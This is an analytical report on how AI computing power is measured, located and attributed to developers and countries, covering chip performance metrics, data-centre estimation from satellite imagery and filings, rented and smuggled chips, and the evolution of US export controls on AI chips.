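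Long conversations favour the H20 again. Each one needs its own store of intermediate results, which the chips read for every new token and cannot share between users. If each store takes 10 GB, the H100 server has room for 24 conversations alongside the weights, and the H20 server has room for 36. Both need about 24 milliseconds to produce a token for every user, so the H20 server produces 1,500 tokens a second in total and the H100 server 1,000. An H20 is therefore equivalent to between 0.15 and 1.5 H100s, depending on the job.

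The same problem affects any limit on aggregate TPP, the sum over many chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, a US rule from early 2025, limits each recipient to a total of 26.9 million TPP a year. That equals about 1,700 H100s or 11,400 H20s, and the H20s would have eight times the total memory bandwidth.

### What a sum of peaks omits

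Epoch AI calls H100-equivalents an imperfect proxy, based on specifications on paper. In November 2026 it added a second measure for inference, the Inference Performance Index. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) bases the index on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, the index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once from AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps. Each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones.

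By this index, Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip sold in racks of 72, is worth eight H200s, which are H100s with more and faster memory. The GB300's peak 8-bit performance is only about 2.5 times the H200's, and it has about twice as much memory.

Such a large difference can arise because the size of the scale-up domain affects how much of each chip's memory is available for users. For example, a model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up 1,000 GB. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB of memory, which leaves 16 GB per chip for conversations. A rack of 72 GB300s has about 20,700 GB, which leaves 274 GB per chip, or 17 times as much. The H200 operator could spread the weights over several servers, but the chips would then have to exchange data over slower links.

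The index also gives a higher estimate of growth than peak throughput does. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, total capacity for this kind of inference grew 4.6-fold, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1, while total 8-bit peak throughput grew 2.6-fold. Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the inference capacity but 50% of the peak throughput.

Adding up peak throughput understates the step from the H200 to the GB300, but would overstate the step from the GB300 to Rubin. Epoch AI expects Rubin to be worth 2.2 GB300s on the index, although its 8-bit peak is 3.5 times as high. Rubin has the same amount of memory as a GB300, which probably explains much of the difference.

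The index leaves out software. When Epoch AI checked it against the model Kimi K3, a GB300's actual throughput was about half the estimate. A similar gap can make a total misleading when one country's chips have more mature software than another's, as Nvidia's do compared with Huawei's.

Neither measure accounts for wear or breakdowns. *AI Chip Sales* counts chips that manufacturers have delivered, some of which may not be installed yet, and does not subtract retired chips. Epoch AI considers the error from retired chips small, because deliveries have grown so fast that recent chips make up most of the total. Its estimates of how many chips exist typically have a 90% range of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. For inference, the choice of measure can therefore matter more than errors in the count.

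### Two sites with the same total

Suppose sites A and B each have 16,384 H100s, in 2,048 servers of eight. Site A has joined its servers into one cluster, as Meta did for Llama 3. Site B's servers have only ordinary internet connections. Both sites have the same total of 16,384 H100-equivalents, or about 259 million TPP.

At 40% utilisation, site A can train the 400-billion-parameter model in about 64 days. Site B cannot train it by the usual methods because training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so the model would need 6,400 GB, and a server has 640 GB.

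In the same 64 days, one server at site B can perform about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, enough under the Chinchilla rule to train a model of about 12 billion parameters. Site B could therefore train 2,048 such models while site A trained one 33 times as large. Low-communication training would let site B's servers combine their work on a model small enough for each to hold, but developers have tried this with tens of copies rather than the thousands site B would need.

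Site B is much more useful for work that divides into independent jobs. Each server can hold the 400-billion-parameter model at 8 bits and answer requests with it. Together, the servers can generate training text, produce attempts for reinforcement learning, or test many small models. Failures also do less damage at Site B, because a broken server interrupts only its own job.

Test results support the view that separate servers can be nearly as productive as linked ones for some inference. In MLPerf, a set of standard tests run by the industry body MLCommons, a server with eight B300s produced 70,326 tokens a second for DeepSeek-R1, and 288 GB300s in 72-chip racks produced 2,494,310, according to Nvidia's results page. That is about 8,800 tokens a second per chip in the small server and 8,700 in the racks. For the largest Llama 3 model, the racks produced about 10% more per chip.

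Speed requirements can change this result. AA-AgentPerf, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, measures how many coding agents a system can serve while keeping each one above a minimum speed. Nvidia reports that a GB300 rack running DeepSeek-V4-Pro served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. It credits the 72-chip domain, better software and 4-bit arithmetic. The figure is for one speed requirement, and a slower one could give a much smaller ratio. But it suggests that site B would lose much of its apparent value if its customers needed fast answers from a large model.

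### Designs that fit the unit badly

H100-equivalents work best for chips that resemble an H100, which has a large processor with separate high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. The American company Cerebras makes a single chip from a whole silicon wafer. According to the technology blog youngju.dev (2026), Cerebras's WSE-3 has a 16-bit peak of 125 petaFLOP/s, 44 GB of on-chip memory and a memory bandwidth of 21,000 TB/s.

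If that peak does not assume sparsity, one wafer equals about 126 H100s in arithmetic, 6,300 in memory bandwidth and half an H100 in memory capacity. Holding the 400-billion-parameter model at 16 bits would take 19 wafers, compared with ten H100s. Measured by arithmetic, those 19 wafers would count as about 2,400 H100-equivalents, even though an operator might have bought them only to fit the model into fast memory. Feeding in the weights from outside the wafer reduces the number needed but loses some of the speed.

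Cerebras uses SRAM, memory that sits on the chip and is very fast but takes up a lot of space. Other companies use SRAM in smaller chips. Groq's inference chip has no HBM, so it would count as zero in any total based on HBM bandwidth, even though it moves data at 150 TB a second.

Amazon's Trainium3SR system, which became available as a limited preview in December 2026, uses a different kind of chip for each phase of inference. An ordinary Trainium3 processes the prompt, and a new SRAM-based chip generates the answer. According to Computertrends, Amazon says its coding model Ergo produces up to 2,200 tokens a second on this system, compared with just over 400 on Trainium3 alone. A sum of the chips' peak operations would miss most of this gain, which comes from faster memory access. But Amazon measured the speed on its own model, and the figure does not measure how many users the system can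 serve at that speed.

The chip company Taalas goes further and builds one model's design into the silicon. Such a chip may run that model very efficiently, but its owner cannot use it to train a model or switch it to a very different one. Its computing power should therefore count towards current inference capacity but not training capacity. The chip also loses most of its value when users want a newer model.

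These designs are probably still too rare to change world totals much. Epoch AI tracks only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together supply the large majority of AI compute. But the total for a company that relies heavily on unusual chips could be far off.

### Alternatives to a single total

The simplest remedy is to publish several numbers for each site, such as peak throughput at each precision, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and link speed. Chip specifications supply most of these. The speed of links between servers is harder to check because it depends on how the owner has wired the building. Limits on several of these measures are also harder to avoid than a limit on one. Nvidia, for example, could make the H20 comply with a rule by cutting its arithmetic speed and leaving its memory alone. But several numbers do not produce a ranking, so someone still has to decide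 how much each one matters for the job in question.

Memory totals would be fairly easy to collect, because only a few companies make HBM in volume. They are also a better guide than TPP to how many long conversations a stock of chips can serve, but they would be a poor guide to training, because an H20 would count as more than an H100. A manufacturer could also avoid a limit on HBM by using SRAM or a slower kind of memory.

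Measured performance reflects software as well as hardware, but the published results are incomplete. insideHPC's *Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google Debut Chips in MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2024) reports that one round of MLPerf had 964 results from 22 organisations. Participation is voluntary, and neither Amazon nor Huawei took part. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that the vast majority of new high-performance hardware also appears not to be tested for the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers by measured speed. A regulator could not calculate a national total from such results without requiring owners to run the tests.

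The results also depend on the task. In Nvidia's MLPerf table, a server of eight B300s is 20% faster than one with eight B200s on DeepSeek-R1, but slightly slower on Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text. Different companies submitted these results, so their software may explain some of the difference. Even on one task, an operator can serve more users at once by giving each slower answers, as Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains. A full result is therefore a curve showing this trade-off, and a company can quote whichever point on it looks best.

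OpenAI's first results for Jalapeño, its own inference chip, show how much this choice matters. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* reports that Jalapeño produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as much output per kilowatt as Nvidia's racks, but that Nvidia's GB300 produced 20–25% more per chip. OpenAI ran the tests itself and left out a common technique for predicting several tokens at once. When the GB300 used that technique, Jalapeño's best lead per kilowatt fell to about 1.5 times.

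Test organisers can make such choices harder to exploit. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* says that companies often submit software built specifically for a benchmark, and that fixed tests soon go out of date. InferenceX uses software available to the AI community and repeats its tests every night. AA-AgentPerf keeps its test tasks private so companies cannot tune their systems to them. Both approaches need continuous access to the hardware, which costs far more than reading a specification sheet and may be impossible to get for chips that a company uses only internally.

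Calculated estimates like Epoch AI's index need only chip specifications, so they can cover chips that nobody has tested, but the result depends on the assumed workload. AA-AgentPerf's requests average about 27,000 tokens, a tenth of the length in Epoch AI's index, and shorter requests make memory capacity less important. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* makes the assumption explicit by estimating capacity for serving one named model, Kimi K2.6. That estimate is concrete, but it has to change whenever a new model replaces Kimi K2.6.

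Another remedy is to count hardware with weak links between chips at less than its full computing power. The US has used a similar adjustment for computer exports, weighting processors by type. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (Federal Register, 2006) explains that the US abandoned its earlier formula because it gave similar scores to machines built from cheap processors and to specialised vector computers, which mattered more for national security. The new formula gives vector processors a weight of 0.9 and others 0.3. Such weights are easy to apply, but they depend on officials' judgement and need revision as designs change.

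No single discount would be right for all AI work, because Site B should get almost full credit for independent inference jobs and almost none for training a very large model. A benchmark that includes communication could help set a discount. *Transformative AI and Compute* discusses one candidate, traversed edges per second, which measures how fast a machine can follow connections through a large network of data. But that task has a different pattern of communication from training a language model, so a high score would not guarantee fast training.

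A simpler approach is to report the total alongside the largest group of chips that can work efficiently on one job. That group has 16,384 chips at site A and eight at site B. An inspector would need to know the network's layout, and an owner could add cables after the inspection. The group can also grow without new cables if the owner adopts a low-communication training method such as Decoupled DiLoCo, so a discount based on the bandwidth that ordinary training needs would undervalue some sites.

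## Finding out where the compute is and who uses it

Adding up the compute of a developer or a country requires finding the chips and working out who controls them. Up to four parties can be involved with the same chip. The owner bought it. The operator runs the building, power supply and network. The tenant rents the chip and decides what software it runs. The final user is the person or company that the software serves. Google owns and operates its TPUs and trains its own Gemini models on them. Other developers rent most of their hardware, so each role may belong to a different company.

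### One developer and its suppliers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rents from many companies at once. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, an announcement from May 2026, lists five arrangements:

- all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, with more than 300 megawatts (MW) and 220,000 Nvidia GPUs
- up to 5 gigawatts (GW) from Amazon, including nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026
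- 5 GW from Google and Broadcom, starting in 2027
- $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud
- $50 billion of American data centres with the company Fluidstack.

Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company spent years building software that assigns work to particular chips and clouds.

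Colossus 1 has a new user but still belongs to SpaceX, which had acquired Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, along with its data centres. Anthropic took over the site's entire capacity while xAI continued to run on Colossus 2, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Upstox reports that Musk said training had already moved there. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), says the company was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 while also giving Anthropic access to part of that site's capacity.

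| Site | Owner | Operator | Tenant | Final users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, before May 2026 | SpaceX | SpaceX | None | xAI and users of Grok |
| Colossus 1, from May 2026 | SpaceX | SpaceX | Anthropic | Anthropic and users of Claude |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | SpaceX | Anthropic, for part of it | Both groups |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic | Anthropic and users of Claude |

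Later arrangements separate the roles further. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company to buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom. The new company will lease the equipment to Anthropic, with deliveries expected from 2027. Records may therefore list the new company as the owner of chips that Anthropic uses.

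The final user can also be hard to identify. Amazon, Google and Microsoft both supply compute and resell Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. If a bank buys Claude through Amazon, Amazon may know more about the bank than Anthropic does, even though Anthropic rents the compute.

### Counting chips as companies sell them

One way to estimate the world's compute is to work backwards from sales. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for Nvidia starts with the company's data-centre revenue and keeps the part that comes from computing products. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, this was $102.3 billion of $115.3 billion. Epoch AI then splits this revenue among chip models, using Nvidia's remarks when reporting earnings, and divides each amount by an estimated price to estimate how many chips were sold.

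The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the assumed price. Nvidia had $111.0 billion of computing revenue from February to October 2025, which would be 3.2 million chips at an average of $35,000 each, or 3.7 million at $30,000. Analysts can check their results against the shipments Nvidia has disclosed for its recent chip generations. Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips, for which it has little direct evidence beyond the large data centres that contain them.

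Epoch AI's total for late 2025 was 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The total grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026, and at that rate it would reach about 41 million by December 2026.

Sales records usually identify the first buyer at best. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI use much of this hardware without owning it, so a ranking by ownership greatly understates what they can do.

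Even estimates of who owns the chips sometimes rest on assumptions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for chip ownership credits all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, and treats Chinese buyers of Huawei's chips as a single group. The assumption about TPUs worked while Google kept them all, but it will no longer hold once Broadcom sells TPUs to other companies, and Epoch AI plans to revise it.

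### Estimating a site from its cooling and power

Another approach is to identify the buildings themselves. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres starts with news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Analysts look for large cooling units outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. In Madison County, Mississippi, for example, Epoch AI found a large area of cleared land and recognised Amazon's buildings by comparing them with a site in Indiana.

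The next step is to estimate the power available to the computing equipment, called IT power, from the heat that the site can remove:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of a unit from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, that is

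144,480 / 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 MW

Permits can also list the generators, because diesel engines and gas turbines pollute the air and need approval. But a company may install fewer generators than it needs to run the whole site, or change its plans after getting the permit. Epoch AI therefore compares several kinds of evidence. For the data centre that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, including cooling, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

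The largest errors come from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model does not cover them. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. Outsiders can check its calculations, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method gives little detail on how to interpret the images. SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies.

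In September 2026, Epoch AI put the IT power of Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Suppose each accelerator, together with its share of the server, uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts. The site then has room for

946,000 / 2 = 473,000 to 946,000 / 1.5 ≈ 631,000 accelerators

The lower number is more realistic for Nvidia's GB200. Nvidia rates this chip at up to 1.2 kilowatts, and Epoch AI multiplies that by 1.74 to include the rest of the server, the network and other equipment. At the resulting 2.1 kilowatts per chip, the site could power about 453,000 chips. If each equals 2.5 H100s, together they would have the computing power of 1.13 million H100s, close to Epoch AI's figure of 1.112 million. This match only weakly confirms the figure, because Epoch AI often calculates compute from power in much the same way. If the site contained H100s using 1.4 kilowatts each, the same electricity would support only about 676,000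 of them.

Owners' statements help, but they can be ambiguous too. According to TechSpot, Epoch AI's evidence for an earlier stage of Colossus 2 included satellite images, gas turbines across the border in Mississippi, and Musk's statement that 110,000 "GB200 GPUs" were running. Nvidia uses the name GB200 for a module with two GPUs, so Musk's figure could mean 110,000 or 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI says such statements usually count individual GPUs.

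By late November 2026, New Carlisle had overtaken Colossus 2 in power but had much less computing capacity, according to Epoch AI:

| Site | Hardware owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |

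New Carlisle has about 10% more power than Colossus 2 but 26% less compute, mainly because it has different chips. A uniform power limit would therefore affect the two sites very differently than a compute limit would.

From outside, an observer can estimate how many chips a building could run, but can't see how many racks are in place or what work they do. Epoch AI notes that these data centres typically use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. A steady supply of power to Colossus 2 would look much the same whether the chips were training Grok, training Claude or answering questions. A photograph also can't show whether the chips form one cluster. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network joins them.

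### Contracts, cloud records and company filings

Unlike satellite images, documents can reveal who is renting a data centre. According to SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites. Forlini reports that later deals raised Anthropic's possible total with SpaceX to $120.5 billion.

An analyst needs a rental price to turn a payment into a number of chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, $1.25 billion would rent about 856,000 chips for a month (730 hours). At $4, it would rent 428,000. Colossus 1 has some 220,000 chips, which would leave 636,000 or 208,000 at Colossus 2. According to the power estimate, 636,000 is more than the whole of Colossus 2 could run, and SpaceX was using part of that site to train Grok. The true price was therefore probably well above $2, if the payment covers only chips at these two sites,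 though neither the payment nor the power estimate could show this alone.

Large contracts can be harder to find than smaller ones. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors observes that Google's and Amazon's huge deals with Anthropic appear in the suppliers' accounts only as part of larger totals, while SpaceX's smaller deal has a named entry. Anthropic's prospectus filled some of the gaps in October 2026. Forlini counted $542–567 billion of commitments for future compute and infrastructure, and UA.News reported that the updated version gave $895.4 billion through 2045. These are sums of money over many years, so neither shows how much compute Anthropic has today.

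The prospectus also leaves out much of what an analyst would need. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic gives no breakdown of its capacity by chip type or in gigawatts. The prospectus does show that less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so this split could change from month to month.

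A signed contract does not guarantee a working data centre. In August 2026, Anthropic agreed to spend $45 billion renting capacity in West Virginia from the data-centre developer Nscale. The Korea Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale, Anthropic in talks for new $45 bil. AI cloud deal* (2026) reports that Microsoft withdrew from another Nscale project after problems with the power connection pushed the expected supply date into the 2030s. An analyst who had counted Microsoft's contract as capacity would have been wrong by years. Analysts can also count the same hardware twice if a large cloud company rents it from a smaller one and then sells access to an AI developer.

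Cloud providers have better evidence in their billing records. A provider that charges by the hour knows which account used which chips and for how long. If a customer used 10,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% utilisation, it performed

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

A cloud provider's bill alone doesn't show whether the customer trained a model. Regular, heavy traffic between thousands of chips would suggest training, whereas inference usually rises and falls with demand. The provider could monitor these patterns without reading the customer's data, but they are only indirect evidence. The account may also belong to a reseller whose customers the provider does not know.

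Anthropic considers what these records reveal a business risk. It warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply its compute and compete with it, may "gain insight" into its operations and compute needs. But each supplier sees only the computing it provides. Anthropic's software spreads work across all of them, so only Anthropic can easily work out the total.

### How complete are the public data?

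For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled public information on 500 systems dating from 2019 to 2025. They estimated that their data covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The United States had about 75% of the performance in their data and China about 15%. Tech Jacks Solutions reports the same estimated coverage for Epoch AI's related GPU Clusters database.

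That database relies mostly on company statements and media reports. Epoch AI has a separate collection that adds satellite images and permits. It covered 13 large American data centres at launch, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it had 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By early December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%.

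This range is wide partly because the calculation compares capacity at observed sites with a world total estimated from chip sales. If Epoch AI has overestimated sales, its site data are more complete than they appear. The two methods do not independently confirm each other.

Coverage is also uneven. Only three of the 86 sites in Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data, were in China, and according to the chart this reflects what outsiders can verify. In the US, local permits are often online, while elsewhere analysts may have little beyond satellite images. Data centres below 100 MW are easier to miss everywhere, and together they could hold a significant share of the world's compute. Even for the sites it covers, Epoch AI labels its identifications of owners and users as confident, likely or speculative.

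Customs records give a broader picture of how compute is spread across countries. From these records and estimates of domestic production, Epoch AI concludes that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. These shares roughly match those of Pilz and colleagues, who used very different methods. But customs records include only what importers declare.

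### Smuggled chips and rented chips abroad

Smuggling affects estimates of where chips are more than estimates of how many there are. If a reseller in Southeast Asia buys Nvidia servers and illegally sends them to China, the chips still count towards Nvidia's revenue and the estimated world total, but customs-based data may place them in the country that declared the import.

In a Center for a New American Security report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would make up less than 1% of the world's total compute at the end of 2025. If China had a tenth of that total, they would make up nearly 9% of China's compute. Smuggling could therefore matter a great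 deal to Chinese developers while barely affecting world figures. However, the range is too wide to tell whether smuggling was a minor or a main source of advanced chips.

Court cases establish only a minimum for the scale of chip smuggling. In December 2025, the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, or 4% of the central estimate for 2024. The difference might mean that most smugglers escape detection or that the estimate is too high.

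A Chinese company can also use chips that never enter China. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. They used the data to train AI models on about 300 rented servers containing Nvidia chips. If each server had eight chips, the engineers used about 2,400 chips, far fewer than a frontier developer uses. Sales and customs records would correctly show that these chips were in Malaysia, but not that a Chinese company was using them.

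Malaysia now has capacity for much larger jobs. Epoch AI lists the DayOne Nusajaya data centre in Johor Bahru as the fifth largest in its data by power, at 473 MW. At 2 kilowatts per accelerator, it could run about 236,000 accelerators. We can infer little about its tenants' nationality from its location and size.

### What linking and renting hide

These gaps matter more when training is spread across several sites. A developer could train one model at five sites of 90 MW each, all small enough for analysts to miss. Together the sites would have 450 MW, enough for about 225,000 accelerators at 2 kW each, or roughly half as many as Colossus 2 has. An observer who found one site would see a fifth of the run and might mistake the site for an ordinary commercial data centre.

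Heavy traffic between sites could reveal the connection, but in the earlier two-site example, infrequent exchanges and 4-bit values cut the traffic to 11 gigabits a second. That would not stand out among a large data centre's other traffic. Low-communication training therefore makes a distributed run both easier to carry out and harder to find.

The opposite problem arises when several tenants share a site. Crediting all of Colossus 2 to SpaceX would overstate the computing power available to train Grok, and crediting it all to Anthropic would do the same for Claude. Without the contract terms, an analyst can only guess how the companies divide the site.

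A data centre's tenants can also change much faster than its buildings. Anthropic expected access to more than 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 within a month of announcing the agreement. The deal required no new chips, and satellite images would have shown no construction. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so the capacity could soon move again. A ranking of AI developers by compute can be out of date within a few months even if every site estimate is correct.

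Still, nobody has found a practical way to hide the largest sites. Epoch AI reports that they can go from empty land to operation in less than two years, which still leaves plenty of time to photograph the cleared ground, the roofs and the cooling equipment. It expects designs without visible external cooling to become less practical as more powerful chips concentrate more heat in each building. Epoch AI also studied Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, although there is little public information about Chinese data centres. That site had a capacity of about 78,000 H100-equivalents, only about 7% of that of Colossus 2.

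A developer could avoid attention by using many small sites, but it would need more buildings, staff and power connections, and training across distant sites would be less efficient. These drawbacks make concealment unattractive to a company racing to build the best model. They are less likely to deter a government that wants to keep a programme secret, or someone who needs far less compute than a frontier training run.

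### Duties to disclose

Much of the evidence above comes from filings required by laws with other purposes. Air-quality rules require companies to describe their generators, and securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to describe their major commitments. These filings can leave out important sites, because a private company with no plans to go public may never publish its contracts, and a data centre with a reliable grid connection may file little about its computing equipment.

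Rules written for data centres can require more information. In 2024 the European Union began requiring data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy use annually. That threshold is low enough to include a site with a few hundred accelerators, but the reports cover energy and efficiency and do not identify who trained a model there.

Malaysia has focused on the movement of chips. In July 2025, its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export US-made high-performance AI chips or ship them through the country. This gives officials a chance to stop a shipment to China. The permit rule would not have affected the engineers with the hard drives, because the chips they rented stayed in Malaysia. To find such cases, a government would need data-centre operators to report their tenants, and tenants that resell capacity to report their own customers. Operators would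 have to check identities and protect commercially sensitive records, and officials would need a way to verify the reports.

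## Export rules: from the single chip to linked data centres

In November 2026 the US government began holding data-centre operators abroad responsible for their tenants. Its earlier export rules were based on measurements of single computers, and later of single chips, and buyers kept assembling the same computing power from parts the rules allowed.

### Limits on single machines and chips

In the 1990s, American exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a set theoretical speed to countries such as China. The government raised the limit several times as ordinary computers got faster. Because the limit applied to each machine separately, a buyer could order many computers below it and connect them. The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, concluded in 2000 that controls on individual machines could not prevent this. The weighted formula of 2006 could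 not stop buyers from connecting machines after delivery either.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed similar limits on AI chips in October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* restricted both the chips and their use in supercomputers. The rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange at least 600 GB a second with other chips.

Nvidia's A100 only just met both conditions. Nvidia only had to get below one threshold, so it made the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but links of 400 GB a second. It did the same with the H800, cutting the H100's links from 900 GB a second to 400.

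Slower links did limited harm. In the Falcon-180B example, the A800's links would raise the time for combining results across eight chips from 0.3 to 0.44 milliseconds, making the whole calculation 6% longer. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which also have slower links.

The 2022 rule did count linked chips in one case, when it defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaFLOP/s at 64 bits inside a space of 41,600 cubic feet, or about 1,180 cubic metres. Roughly 1,500 H100s in one large hall would have met this definition, but the same chips spread over several distant buildings would not.

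In October 2023 BIS replaced the condition on link speed with one on performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. The rule now covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, regardless of its link speed, including the A800 and H800. Chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 also needed a licence unless their density was below 1.6. Nvidia's H20 has a density of 2.9, but its TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below the lower threshold, so the rule did not cover it. Since the rule no longer restricted link speed, the H20 could also have the H100's full 900 GB a second.

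### Country totals and the question of rented chips

The 2023 rule also restricted exports to any country if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. It did not specify whether this covered chips in Malaysia that a Chinese company only rents. Chinese companies rented a lot of computing power. On ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was a top customer of the cloud companies Oracle and Google. He also said that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, partly for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

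BIS proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any who could train a large model. According to Ankura's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* (2024), the proposal also covered foreign resellers of American services but, as written, did not apply to other foreign providers.

A year later, the outgoing Biden administration tried to ration the chips themselves. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, divided the world into three groups. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains that 18 allies could import without limit, while BIS would normally refuse licences for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country had a default total of

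790 million TPP / 15,800 ≈ 50,000 H100s

A government that made security commitments to the US could get up to double that amount. For comparison, the DayOne site in Johor Bahru alone has enough power for about 236,000 accelerators.

Companies could also earn exemptions from the country totals. An American or allied company with a "universal" authorisation could build data centres in most of the world, but had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the US and certain allied and partner countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). A company from a country in the middle group could apply for a "national" authorisation. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calculated that this would give one company access to more than six times its country's default total. Companies without this authorisation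 would have to compete for what was left of the country's total.

None of this took effect, because in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The administration kept a warning about rented chips. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS said supplying chips to cloud companies that train models for Chinese firms was a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence use.

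Direct sales to China then became easier. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200. The total TPP of a product that a seller ships to China and Macau may not exceed half the total it ships to American customers. Because all units of a product have the same TPP, the seller can ship at most one chip there for every two it ships to American customers. Sales to China therefore depend on continued American demand for a chip that American buyers have reason to replace with newer ones. The Chinese buyer must also screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

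In May 2026, BIS issued guidance on Chinese companies operating abroad. It confirmed that these companies needed licences for chips in any country, but let "bona fide operators" of existing data centres carry on until further notice. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that BIS had not defined that term.

### The limit of 12 million TPP

BIS published its rule on renting chips remotely, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on 19 November 2026, and it took effect that day. According to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

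The main provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. It requires a licence to export advanced chips or servers, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country, if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The same requirement covers related software and technology.

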